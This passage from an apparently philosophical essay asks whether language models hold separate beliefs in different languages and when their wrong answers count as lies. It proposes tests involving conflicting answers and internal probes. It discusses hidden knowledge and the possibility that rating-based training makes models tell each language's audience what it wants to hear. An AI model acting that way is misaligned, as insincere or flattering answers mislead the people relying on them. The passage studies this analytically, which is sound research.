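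It is hardest to tell what a model believes when each answer matches the sources in its own language. Blocked access is unlikely to explain GPT-4's answers about Crimea, since it mentioned the international position in both languages. The answers fit an access table with a different claim in each row, but the model may not represent either claim as true. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe for truth can instead find a related property, such as what most Westerners believe. A model could similarly represent what people who write in Russian or Ukrainian accept, and the two groups can accept different claims without the model contradicting itself. It would then have beliefs about what each group accepts, but perhaps none about Crimea's status. One test is to ask in Russian what Ukrainian sources claim, and then ask which claim is correct.

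### Showing the model both answers

Pierre can't correct himself until he learns that London and Londres are the same city. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* argues that he would then realise his evidence for each belief had been too weak, since London is beautiful in some parts and not in others. He would not give up one belief in favour of the other. A researcher can put a model in the same position by showing it both of its answers in one conversation.

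The Volvo example comes close to this test within one language. Gemma judged each candidate answer separately and gave a 98% probability of "True" to both Volvo Buses and BMW Group. Checking answers this way therefore doesn't ensure that a model will reject one of two incompatible claims, because it is never given both together.

When Ki and colleagues showed models two conflicting articles together, the models favoured the one in the language of the question. A similar test could show a model its own conflicting answers. If it still favoured the answer in the language of the question, that would support separate beliefs, because even seeing the conflict would not unify them. If it chose Meister in both languages, blocked access would be more plausible. If it withdrew both answers, it would be acting like the circumspect Pierre. The test should vary the order of the answers, and it should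 not suggest which is right, because a model may simply agree with the user.

### When a wrong answer is dishonest

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Two conflicting answers don't meet this definition. If the model can't retrieve Meister's name in Hindi, or is less certain of it, the wrong answer is a mistake. If it has a separate belief in Hindi, the answer states that belief. A model with no beliefs can't lie, though it can still mislead people.

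Hidden knowledge comes closer to dishonesty, because the model's activations may favour the right answer while it gives a wrong one. But a liar uses the truth to decide what to avoid saying. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to deceive would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest model would. To show that the Hindi answer is a lie, a researcher would therefore have to show that it depends on the model internally representing the claim about Meister as true. If changing that representation to false leaves the wrong answer unchanged, the hidden knowledge probably didn't influence the answer.

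Answers that match each language's sources also raise a concern about sincerity. A person who knew both claims about Crimea and told each audience the one it preferred would be insincere, even if they had no settled view of their own. Training on human ratings could produce similar behaviour in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein say that this training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, and raters who speak different languages may want to hear different things.

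It is much easier to show that an answer is misleading than to show that it is a lie. If a model confidently gives a Hindi speaker the wrong name, the answer misleads that person regardless of what the model believes.
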